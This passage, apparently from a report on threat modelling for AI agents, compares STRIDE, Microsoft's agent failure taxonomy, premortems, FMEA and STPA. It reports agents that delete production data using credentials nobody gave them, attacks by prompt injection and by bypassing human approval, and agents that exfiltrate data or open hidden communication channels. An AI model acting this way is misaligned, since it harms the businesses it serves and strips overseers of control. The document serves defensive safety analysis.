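Not all of these six types of threat apply to every part of the drawing. A running program is open to all six, for instance, while a data store is open to only some, including tampering. For each part, the analyst works through a checklist of specific threats under each type that applies.

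The team then decides whether to remove the risky feature, add a control or accept the risk. It answers the last question by checking that the drawing matches the real system and testing whether the controls work.

Agents are harder to diagram than ordinary programs, which send data along routes their developers chose. An agent chooses its route as it works, and one with a command line can find routes that nobody put in the diagram. The diagram therefore has to include everything the agent could reach. At PocketOS, a diagram of the intended task would have connected the agent only to staging, while one based on credentials would have shown that the agent could use the forgotten token to reach the production volumes and their backups.

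The arrows also mean something different, because any arrow that carries data to a language model can carry instructions too. The model receives both as the same kind of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, consider prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, partly because it can lead to others.

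### Example: a support agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers and to refund up to $100 without approval. A supervisor has to approve larger refunds. A basic drawing would show the customer, the agent, the order database and the payment company. The shop would then add the agent's tools, memory, credentials, outside content and any other agents it deals with. One threat for each might look like this:

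| Part of the drawing | What could go wrong | Response | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool: refund requests | The payment company makes a refund, but its confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again | Number each refund so that the payment company rejects repeats | Drop a confirmation in a copy of the system and count the refunds |
| Memory: notes on past conversations | The agent saves a customer's claim about free returns and later treats it as shop policy | Read policy only from the shop's own document | Put a false claim in the notes and request a refund |
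| Credential: the payment key | The key also allows payments to any bank account | Use a key that can only return money to the card that paid | Try to pay another account with the key |
| Outside content: emails and attachments | Text in an attachment changes the amount the agent refunds | Have ordinary code cap the refund at what the order record shows the customer paid | Send a test attachment and inspect the payment request |
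| Other agent: a fraud checker | The checker is offline and the refund agent takes its silence as approval | Have ordinary code block refunds that the checker has not approved | Switch the checker off |

None of these responses relies on telling the model to be careful. The payment company will reject a repeated refund number whatever the agent was trying to do, so this control also covers repeats whose causes the team never considered.

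The shop may decide to accept some risks. Customers can lie about a broken mug, and a human clerk would often believe them too. If the shop also limits the agent to 40 refunds a day, it can lose at most $4,000 a day this way without a supervisor's approval, and can decide whether that is tolerable.

The last column matters because a team can identify a possible failure in its threat model and still never test for it.

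### Microsoft's list as a test of foresight

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of agent failure modes in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Comparing the two editions gives some idea of how well specialists can anticipate failures.

Bryan and colleagues described 27 failure modes in the first edition. They used interviews, code reviews, tests of existing systems and FMEA, which lists how each component can fail and with what effect. They classed 10 modes as unique to agents and 17 as familiar from other AI systems but more serious in agents. They cautioned that the list was not exhaustive. Microsoft recommended that engineers use it while designing an agent.

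Some of the sample scenarios that Bryan and colleagues published look similar to the PocketOS deletion, which happened about a year later. In one, an agent has to add entries to a nearly full database, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. In another, a user discussing a single record asks an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Their list also included incorrect permissions and excessive agency, meaning that an agent has too much freedom to act.

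However, that is only partial foresight. The incorrect permissions scenario involves an attacker extracting personnel data, and the excessive agency scenario involves an agent that dismisses an employee when a manager only wanted advice. A PocketOS engineer who read both would still have had to work out that a coding agent might pick up a forgotten token. The broad categories fit the incident well, but they would also fit many others.

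The second edition added seven categories, listed below with descriptions from Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* and the nearest entry from the first edition. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools.

| Category added in 2026 | What goes wrong | Nearest entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Malicious functions |
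| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's goal | Agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims permissions it lacks and another agent believes it | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that operates a screen follows instructions hidden in what it sees | No close match |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later decisions | Memory poisoning |
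| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the connection between the agent and its tools | Function compromise |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how its tools or safeguards work | No close match |

Microsoft itself relates goal hijacking and MCP abuse to the older entries, and says that the visual attack has no meaningful precedent in the first edition. The other matches are approximate. Several of the additions make a broad category more specific, so the first edition missed fewer than seven entirely separate kinds of failure. The added detail is useful to a design team, which can do more with "another agent may claim permissions it lacks" than with "impersonation".

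Other additions followed changes in technology. Agents that operate a screen moved from research into live use during the year. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, appeared in January 2026, and an audit soon after found 512 vulnerabilities. A design team in April 2025 could have anticipated problems with third-party plugins in general but could not have examined OpenClaw itself.

Microsoft writes that a year of red teaming confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but does not identify the falsified ones in its announcement. Most predictions in the first edition are only that a failure can happen, which is difficult to disprove by testing. Including how often each failure should appear would make the list a better test of foresight.

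The first edition did list the bypassing of human approval. Bryan and colleagues explained that it would matter more with agents because people would approve fewer actions, so each approval would protect more. Over the next year, Microsoft's red team exploited this failure mode more consistently than any other. The team also carried out several attacks that needed no human interaction after someone had started the agent.

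At least at Microsoft, someone had anticipated this failure, but the announcement does not explain why it persisted. The teams that built the systems may not have read the list or tested their approval steps, or they may have found a weakness and released the product anyway. The announcement reports a "very high frequency" but not how many systems the red team tested. Red teamers also choose what to attack, and they knew their own list, so the result does not show how often approval fails in ordinary use.

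Microsoft proposes that the approval step split a compound action into its parts and describe each one from the actual tool calls, because the agent's own description may be misleading. Fixed rules should determine when a person has to approve, with stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo. For the refund agent, the supervisor's screen should take the order number, amount and recipient directly from the payment request, and ordinary code should enforce the $100 limit.

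Microsoft calls the new edition "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". For each category, a team should ask whether the failure can occur in its own system, under what conditions, and which control would prevent or detect it.

### How many listed threats do analysts miss?

Even when a threat is on the checklist, analysts often fail to apply it to the system they are analysing. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured this with 57 master's students in computer science. The students worked in small teams and used STRIDE to analyse a system for publishing digital newspapers. They had Microsoft's catalogue of threats, about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour supervised session and roughly ten more days to finish.

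In the first two years of the study, two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and marked ten teams' reports. On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 incorrect ones. The average team missed 64% of the applicable threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls and missed 69%. Between 19% and 24% of reported threats were incorrect.

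Results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The most successful team had the smallest drawing, with seven elements, but also reported the most incorrect threats (15). Among the first ten teams, those that spent longer did not reliably find more threats. These ten teams took an average of 33 minutes to find each correct threat, excluding write-up time.

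Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed. A team that has listed several pages of threats can easily believe it has finished.

The study counted only missed threats that were in the catalogue the students used, so the true share of missed threats may be higher. However, the students worked on only one system, and experienced analysts may do better. The students' training was not unusually poor. They had three lectures of two and a half hours each, while Scandariato and colleagues cite a report that most practitioners at Microsoft had at most two hours.

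In the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams repeatedly forgot, which suggests that a second, independent analysis could help. If two teams each miss 64% of threats and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss about 41% (0.64²). Real teams share training and assumptions, so the gain would probably be smaller.

The analysis did seem to improve the students' designs. In the third year, teams wrote security requirements both before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team neglected authentication (establishing who a user is), although the assignment explicitly asked for it. None included deletion in its rules about who could do what, or planned for those rules failing. Afterwards, they added time limits on login sessions, monitoring of suspicious logins and second layers of protection. Scandariato and colleagues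 treat this as a preliminary observation because there were only four teams and the controls were loose.

When a team considers risk may also affect which threats it finds. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. Those who left risk until last finished early and found more medium- and low-priority threats. The techniques did not differ in how productively or how soon participants found high-priority threats, so the risk-first participants may have found more of them because they worked longer.

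### Three methods for generative AI

STRIDE predates language models, and several researchers have adapted threat modelling to them. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched for such methods in June 2025 and narrowed 337 candidate papers to eight. They applied three methods to a small German company's system, which reads customers' emails and attachments and writes market reports for them.

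The AI-as-a-Service framework builds on STRIDE. ADMIn focuses on attacks through datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI includes software that uses public databases of attacks on AI. The researchers applied all three to the parts of the system that used generative AI and compared the results with a ten-category list from OWASP, a software security non-profit. One of the ten categories did not apply to this system.

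| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
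| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The best two methods therefore covered four of the nine applicable categories. All three did fairly well on threats that enter through a model's data and inputs. None covered excessive agency, the category closest to the PocketOS incident and to a support agent that refunds too much. A team could follow any of these methods correctly and still not ask what the agent might do with its permissions.

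Seven members of the company's development team then rated the three methods on a six-point scale in seven areas, such as whether they found important threats and how much effort they would take. ThreatFinderAI came first in all seven. All three got their lowest ratings for threats that involve how people use the system. One developer said of data leaking through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

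That comment suggests that a method can reveal a failure nobody on a team had thought of. But the researchers did the analysis and the developers only read a report about it, so the developers' ratings of effort are guesses. The study also covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which OWASP category. When asked what would make them adopt a method, the developers wanted templates, a short training session, clear ownership and a link to their existing task-tracking software. The last two would help with faults that a team finds but doesn't fix.

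### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for people who have doubts about a plan but don't voice them. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it in five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons that would normally seem impolite to mention.
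4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a premortem for the refund agent, the leader might announce that the shop has switched the agent off after it paid out $200,000 by mistake. An engineer may write about duplicate requests. Someone from accounts may write that nobody compares refunds with returned goods until the end of the month, which an engineer drawing the system might not know.

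In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing at a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. People in the room knew about both the problem and the solution, so a premortem can bring out faults that somebody has noticed but not raised. It can't supply information that nobody in the room has, so one held only by PocketOS staff would probably not have revealed how Railway's API handled deletions.

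The evidence most often cited for premortems is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the experiment does not support Klein's claim that imagining an outcome had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. A team that would normally think of ten reasons might think of 13 in a premortem, but the experiment does not show that the extra three would be correct or useful.

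Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed reduced students' confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence helps a team that is too sure of a bad plan, but it does not show that the students found the plan's real weaknesses.

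*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found a similar fall in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, described in *The premortem*, comes closest to testing whether premortems find real problems. In it, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse, using either ordinary brainstorming or a premortem. Experts who did not know which technique a team had used scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found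 significantly more risks that scored well on both. The exercise was based on a real project, and the premortem teams also more often identified the serious, hard-to-predict problems that had occurred in that project and that its planners had missed.

Those results come from one scenario, and planning a torpedo fuse raises different problems from designing an agent. But the experiment is much better evidence for premortems than the 30% figure, because it compared people's predictions with what had actually happened.

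Evidence from working teams is favourable but less rigorous. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. It reported that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. However, the site already valued premortems and had put them forward as an example to others.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that premortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A team designing an agent might write that the model provider released a bad update, and overlook its own decision to give the agent an access key with broad permissions. The leader could ask for at least one cause that starts with a choice the team made, although the study doesn't show whether that would correct the bias.

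*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, early in a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but few teams scaled back their designs. A team building an agent would make the same mistake if it agreed that the agent had too many tools and then launched it with all of them.

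### Do catalogues narrow the search?

Critics argue that catalogues direct attention towards known failures, and the studies give this some support. Scandariato and colleagues' students found more threats involving tampering, disclosure and denial of service than in STRIDE's other three categories. STRIDE applies those three to more parts of a diagram and gives them longer checklists, so the students spent more effort on them. The three newer methods all missed excessive agency, and a developer who trusted any of them might conclude that the risk did not exist.

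The main reply is that people without a catalogue also overlook familiar problems. Before using STRIDE, the students neglected authentication even though they had been asked to consider it. The developers at the German company learned of a data leak that they didn't think they would have found on their own. Using a catalogue to catch such omissions takes little effort, and Microsoft's second edition shows that a catalogue can improve with experience.

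A team can also use both approaches. People can write their own lists first, as in a premortem, before they see the catalogue's categories, and then use the catalogue to look for gaps. Writing the lists takes only a few minutes, so little time is lost even if it adds only one or two failures. None of these studies tested whether this order works better than starting with the catalogue.

Both approaches are hard to apply to a very large system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a March 2026 workshop where 30 experts discussed the risks of agents. The paper recommends threat models and an analysis of causes and effects before anyone approves a system, including cases where one agent's failure causes failures in others. It also warns that there may be more interacting components than a human analyst can reason about, and suggests that analysts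 may need help from AI. The refund agent's drawing fits on one page, but a company with hundreds of agents that call one another would need a way to decide which connections to examine first.

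## Failure mode analysis and STPA applied to an agent

A premortem collects the failures that participants happen to think of. Safety engineers also use methods in which a team examines a system in a fixed order, so that nobody skips a part because it seems uninteresting. In FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), the team lists how each component can fail. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the team looks for conditions in which each control action, such as a command or an approval, would be unsafe. Teams use both methods mainly to find failures that nobody has thought of. Hospitals have used FMEA since the early 1990s, and studies there suggest that even careful teams miss many failures.

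### How FMEA works

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the method in five steps. A team chooses a high-risk process, brings together people from different professions, and draws the process as a flowchart, listing the possible failures with their causes and effects. It then scores each failure and recommends changes.

The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the failure is likely to happen), and detectability (how hard it would be to notice, where 10 means it would almost certainly go unseen). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

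One component of the online shop's refund agent is its connection to the payment company. A network fault (the cause) can make the connection lose a confirmation (the failure mode), and the customer then gets two refunds (the effect). The team might score this 5 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detectability, which multiply to 140.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. It lists places where failures start, including data, models, tools, governance and the people around the system, and adds planning and action for agents. Causes include unclear rules about when to call in a colleague and a change in an outside service's data format. For each failure mode, the analyst also records an observable signal. This helps with silent failures because the team has to name something that a person or a monitor could see.

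### Why the product of the scores misleads

Suppose a team scores two failures of a coding agent. Deleting live data gets 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 9 for detectability. A recurring minor formatting error gets 4, 9 and 5. Multiplying the three scores gives 180 in both cases, so the two failures rank equally.

The deletion is more important than the formatting error. If the deletion costs $500,000 and happens once in ten years, it costs an average of $50,000 a year. If the formatting error costs $50 and happens twice a week, it costs about $5,200 a year.

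The scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nothing in the scale makes it twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues list several consequences, drawing on earlier work by the engineer J. B. Bowles:

- Only 120 different products are possible, and very different failures can share one. A product of 60 can come from 24 combinations of scores.
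- The possible products are unevenly spaced. The highest is 1,000, and the next is 900.
- A one-point change in severity has inconsistent effects. If the other two scores are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the product. If they are 3 and 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24.

A team can also lower the number without making anything safer. If it adds a log of deletions and changes the detectability score from 9 to 7, the first failure's number drops from 180 to 140, even if nobody reads the log until the data is gone. Shebl and colleagues warn that people may start working to reduce the numbers instead of protecting patients. They think teams don't need scores to discuss potential failures.

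The occurrence score is especially doubtful for agents. After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, so a low score for a rare failure is usually a guess. A sensible rule is to require a response to every failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product of its three scores, and to use the occurrence and detection scores only to rank the rest.

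### How STPA works

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out the method in four stages, which a team could apply to a coding agent as follows:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The team lists outcomes it cannot accept, such as losing customers' bookings. It then lists hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. One hazard is that an agent can delete both the live data and the only recent backup. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, that no agent may be able to delete both.
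2. **The control structure.** The team draws who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent. Arrows show control actions in one direction and feedback in the other. At PocketOS, a developer instructed the agent, the agent sent requests to Railway's programming interface, and the interface changed the storage volume.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each control action and looks for ways in which it could lead to a hazard.
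4. **Loss scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action might happen. One common reason is a flawed process model, which means that a controller acts on a mistaken picture of whatever it controls.

The third stage uses four types of unsafe action. For a supervisor who oversees the refund agent, they might be:

- **Not provided:** the supervisor does not suspend the agent while it is paying false claims.
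- **Provided when unsafe:** the supervisor approves a refund to a fraudster.
- **Wrongly timed or ordered:** the supervisor rejects a refund after the agent has paid it.
- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** the supervisor suspends the agent during an attack but lifts the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault.

Some analysts divide these further. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists six types, because it separates bad timing from wrong order, and stopping early from continuing too long. A longer list takes more time to work through but makes it harder to overlook a type. Not every type applies to every action. For example, deleting a volume takes only a moment, so it cannot go on too long.

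### Both methods applied to the PocketOS agent

The table below analyses a coding agent with the same access as the PocketOS agent. The last column shows whether an analyst could have written the entry before the deletion on 24 April. A "yes" requires either an earlier record or evidence the team could have found by inspecting its own system.

| Method | Component or control action | What could go wrong | Could an analyst have written it beforehand? |
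|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Staging login | The details do not match, so the agent cannot finish its task | Yes, this is a routine fault |
| FMEA | Model | It uses a credential that nobody gave it | Yes, from Anthropic's February system card |
| FMEA | Token for web domains | It expires, or an outsider steals it | Yes, these are standard questions about credentials |
| FMEA | Storage volume | Someone wipes it by mistake, which also deletes the attached backups | Yes, from Railway's documentation |
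| STPA: not provided | Cursor blocks a destructive command | The block fails | Yes, from earlier reports about Cursor |
| STPA: not provided | Railway delays a deletion by 48 hours | The delay does not cover the programming interface | At Railway, yes; at PocketOS, only by asking or by finding the forum reply of 13 April |
| STPA: provided when unsafe | The agent deletes a volume | The volume is in production | Yes in general, but only a check of the token would show that it allowed this |
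| STPA: wrong order | The agent deletes a volume | It has not yet checked which environments use the volume | Yes |
| STPA: continued too long | PocketOS keeps a token where the agent can read it | The token stays there when nobody is changing domains | Yes, from a list of stored credentials |
| STPA: provided when unsafe | PocketOS restores an old backup | A recent copy exists, but the screen shows no sign of it | Probably not |

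The entry about Cursor is based on cases that Crane collected after the deletion. In one, from December 2025, an agent deleted files and shut down running programs after its user told it not to run anything. Four months before Crane's own incident, a member of Cursor's team publicly acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict the agent.

The token is harder to judge because the two accounts differ. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab describes four levels of access, including tokens for a single project that customers could restrict to one environment. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. But none of the four levels is specifically for managing domains, so Crane's complaint about operations seems fair. Either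 way, an analyst who asked what the token permitted would have had a reason to replace it or move it off the machine.

The last entry is different because there is no earlier record of anyone tracing what the screen would show after a deletion through the API, although someone at Railway could have done so.

Nine of the ten entries were at least partly available in advance, but that count is weak evidence of foresight because the entries were selected based on the known outcome. An analyst working in March would have written many others. If the system had 25 control actions, the four types would have produced 100 entries, and only a few would have concerned this accident. Ranking by severity would have helped, since the loss of all production data belongs near the top of any list. The multiplied score could have ranked the same entry no higher than a formatting error.

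### When every component works as designed

FMEA tends to miss accidents in which no component fails. At PocketOS, the valid token gave access, the interface carried out an authenticated request, and deleting the volume also deleted its backups, as documented. An analyst reviewing these components would naturally ask what happens if the token expires or the interface rejects a valid request, but answering those questions would not have helped them foresee the accident.

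*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) traces STPA to the accident model of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. In that model, most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions between working components, or with inadequate control over them. Wu's assistant, which went silent for 13 hours although each of its parts worked, is a small example.

In STPA, the analyst instead asks when it would be unsafe for Railway's interface to carry out an authenticated deletion. One such case is when the sender is wrong about which volume the request will delete, as happened to the customer who lost a database on 13 April. Abdelwahab writes that the interface had always run whatever an authenticated sender requested, and that automated scripts relied on this. The design depended on whoever wrote the request knowing what it would do. Agents made that less safe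 to assume, even though the interface had not changed. Such a change in circumstances is a recognised cause of loss scenarios in STPA.

The two methods overlap. An analyst using FMEA can treat "the agent repairs a login problem" as a step in a process and list "it deletes something" as a failure of that step. The FMEA part of the table also includes the model's tendency to take credentials. But each FMEA entry concerns one component, so someone still has to connect that tendency with the token's permissions and the location of the backups. STPA makes that connection more likely because the analyst follows a command from the controller that sends it to the data the command changes. None of the studies discussed here had separate teams apply the two methods to the same agent and compared their findings.

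### An STPA of an AI company's research agent

Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can write code, run experiments and browse the web, and it works with confidential material. The company does not know how far it can trust the agent. The scenario came from a paper by Korbak and colleagues, who had sketched a safety case for it, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

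Mylius listed six losses and worked from 18 hazards. To keep the demonstration manageable, he followed one hazard, the agent sending confidential data out of the company, and developed scenarios for four unsafe control actions. In one, staff notice an attempt to send data out but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, software sends a command to clear the agent's memory, but the command fails and there is no way to check whether it worked. In a third, a human reviewer approves work they should have rejected.

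The analysis therefore included human, organisational and operational causes as well as technical ones. Mylius concludes that it made explicit several factors the safety case would need to address. The delayed shutdown is a failure that happens after somebody has noticed a problem, and component lists rarely cover such failures. It resembles what happened nine months later, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a run continue, although their reasons are unknown.

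One of the 18 hazards was an agent creating unauthorised communication channels. Mylius's paper is dated September 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents began using a package server as a message board. His example was a hidden connection to an outside service, not messages between agents, so he did not predict the incident. But a reviewer who applied the general hazard to OpenAI's sandboxes would have had to ask which shared systems the agents could write to.

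The paper demonstrates STPA but does not test its accuracy. Korbak and colleagues did not mean their sketch to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it does not show that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius accepts that another systematic approach might have found the same causes. He analysed a published scenario, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

He did not measure how much work his own analysis took. His main evidence on this is a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, or about five months of one person's work if part-time meant half their hours. According to the pilot's report, identifying the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if Google had done the analysis at the start. That is encouraging, but the judgment was made after the incidents, when hindsight makes causes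 look easier to find, and it concerned the reliability of Google's services, not AI agents.

Mylius suggests that a company new to STPA start with one or two people and one threat, record the hours spent and the new scenarios found, and then decide whether to continue. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. He expects later analyses to take less work because teams can reuse much of the control structure. He tells critics who find STPA too slow for a fast-moving company that a team can develop scenarios only for the losses it cares about most. The team would still have to draw the control structure in detail.

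### How much do careful teams miss?

Better evidence on completeness comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared lists of possible failures with each other and with real incidents. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams in an English hospital trust. In 2009, each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 within the scope of the analysis.

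The teams had listed the type of failure that occurred in 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%. Of the nine they missed, seven involved omitted doses and two involved prescribing a drug by the wrong route (the way it enters the body). So the teams overlooked only two kinds of failure, but one of them, omitted doses, was the most commonly reported. STPA's first type of unsafe action, "not provided", describes an omitted dose, so it would probably have prompted the teams to list that failure, although nobody tested this.

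The teams' scores also matched the incident reports poorly. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month and rated them as more severe, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but incident reports are a poor standard for comparison. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a reporting system caught only about 6% of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. The incidents also happened before the teams met, so the comparison tested whether people could list failures that had already occurred in their own hospitals, which should be easier than predicting new ones.

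Repeating an analysis with different people gives a different list of failures. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) summarises an earlier study in which Shebl's group compared two FMEA teams. The teams drew the process similarly but listed few of the same failures, and they rated the severity of the ones they shared differently.

Potts and colleagues compared two methods at a London service for patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. One group of five used a hospital version of FMEA for six hours. Another group of five, matched by profession, used SWIFT, a form of brainstorming built on "what if" questions, for two hours. Both groups had the same facilitators and description of the work.

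| | Hospital FMEA | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 72 | 61 |
| Also on the other list | 16 | 17 |
| Partly on the other list | 14 | 11 |
| Not on the other list | 42 | 33 |

The overlap was no better for the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further work. The SWIFT group partly identified five of these and missed the other seven.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, with a method called capture-recapture. Counting partial matches as half, the FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all risks, the total would be about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly more careful formula and estimated 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so roughly 80 would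 be on neither.

That estimate assumes that every risk was equally easy to find and the groups worked independently. But both groups would tend to find the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Differences in wording could hide matches and make it too high. The researchers agreed only moderately when they first compared the lists.

Both groups also missed problems that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major source of danger. It barely appeared on either list because the description of the work covered only what happened inside the service. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but left the question out of the final results because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

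A company analysing an agent can easily draw the boundary in the same place. The PocketOS accident involved three companies, and an analysis of only PocketOS's own software would have missed how Railway handled deletions. The team could list everything it decides is out of scope and review the list before release. It should also read its past incident reports, since such reports would have revealed the omitted doses in one study and the communication problems in the other.

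These lists all came from hospital staff, mostly in short sessions, and neither study tested STPA. A team would still be unwise to assume that one session is enough for an agent, because an agent's behaviour is less familiar than a clinic's routine. Two small groups working separately will probably find more failure modes than one large group, and the overlap between their lists will show how much to trust the results.

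### What happens when AI drafts the hazard list

Teams can use a language model to fill in the hundreds of entries that make STPA tedious, but results have been mixed. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT and found its work unreliable without human intervention, though a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts. A review, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), lists recurring problems, including missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak countermeasures.

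Tetteh and colleagues built a tool in which a model first proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. Ordinary code then creates an entry pairing each control action with each of the four types of unsafe control action. For each entry, the model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why the type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping an entry, but it can still leave a controller out of the control structure, and the code then creates no entries for that controller.

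The number of unsafe control actions the tool lists depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran it with five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The model that listed the fewest averaged 45 per system, and the one that listed the most averaged 183. Nobody checked how many were correct or important, so a longer list is not necessarily better.

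The researchers also had the tool analyse itself, which they call meta-STPA. An AI tool for safety analysis has its own hazards because it can mislead the engineers who rely on it. They tested whether the tool's analysis would contain 21 principles for writing a sound analysis and eight for governing the tool, such as keeping a record of every call to a model.

| Models used | Principles for the analysis (of 21) | Principles for governing the tool (of 8) |
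|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

The models' instructions already contained all 29 principles, which weakens this as evidence of discovery. The models were not simply repeating them, however, because with the same instructions the weaker pair produced none of the eight governing principles when it analysed hardware. When that pair analysed the tool without any principles in its instructions, it found six of the eight, twice as many as with the full set. But a program counted a principle as present if certain keywords appeared, and a language model that checked the results agreed with it only moderately. An earlier run suggested that stronger instructions improved coverage, but Tetteh and colleagues report that this did not hold up when they repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

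Tetteh and colleagues describe how such tools, left unchecked, can also cite safety standards that do not apply or do not exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their tool checks standards against a reference list and flags vague wording. They also tested the 21 written principles with 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. Adding the principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. The scoring reflected the researchers' own idea of a safe answer, and no practising safety engineers scored the same work for comparison.

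Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, did compare AI with human experts. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of a system that plans radiotherapy automatically, and the larger one had listed 290 failure modes. Staff who knew the system then used four language models to look for failures that the earlier analyses had missed. The models proposed 190:

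- 44 were too vague, implausible or irrelevant
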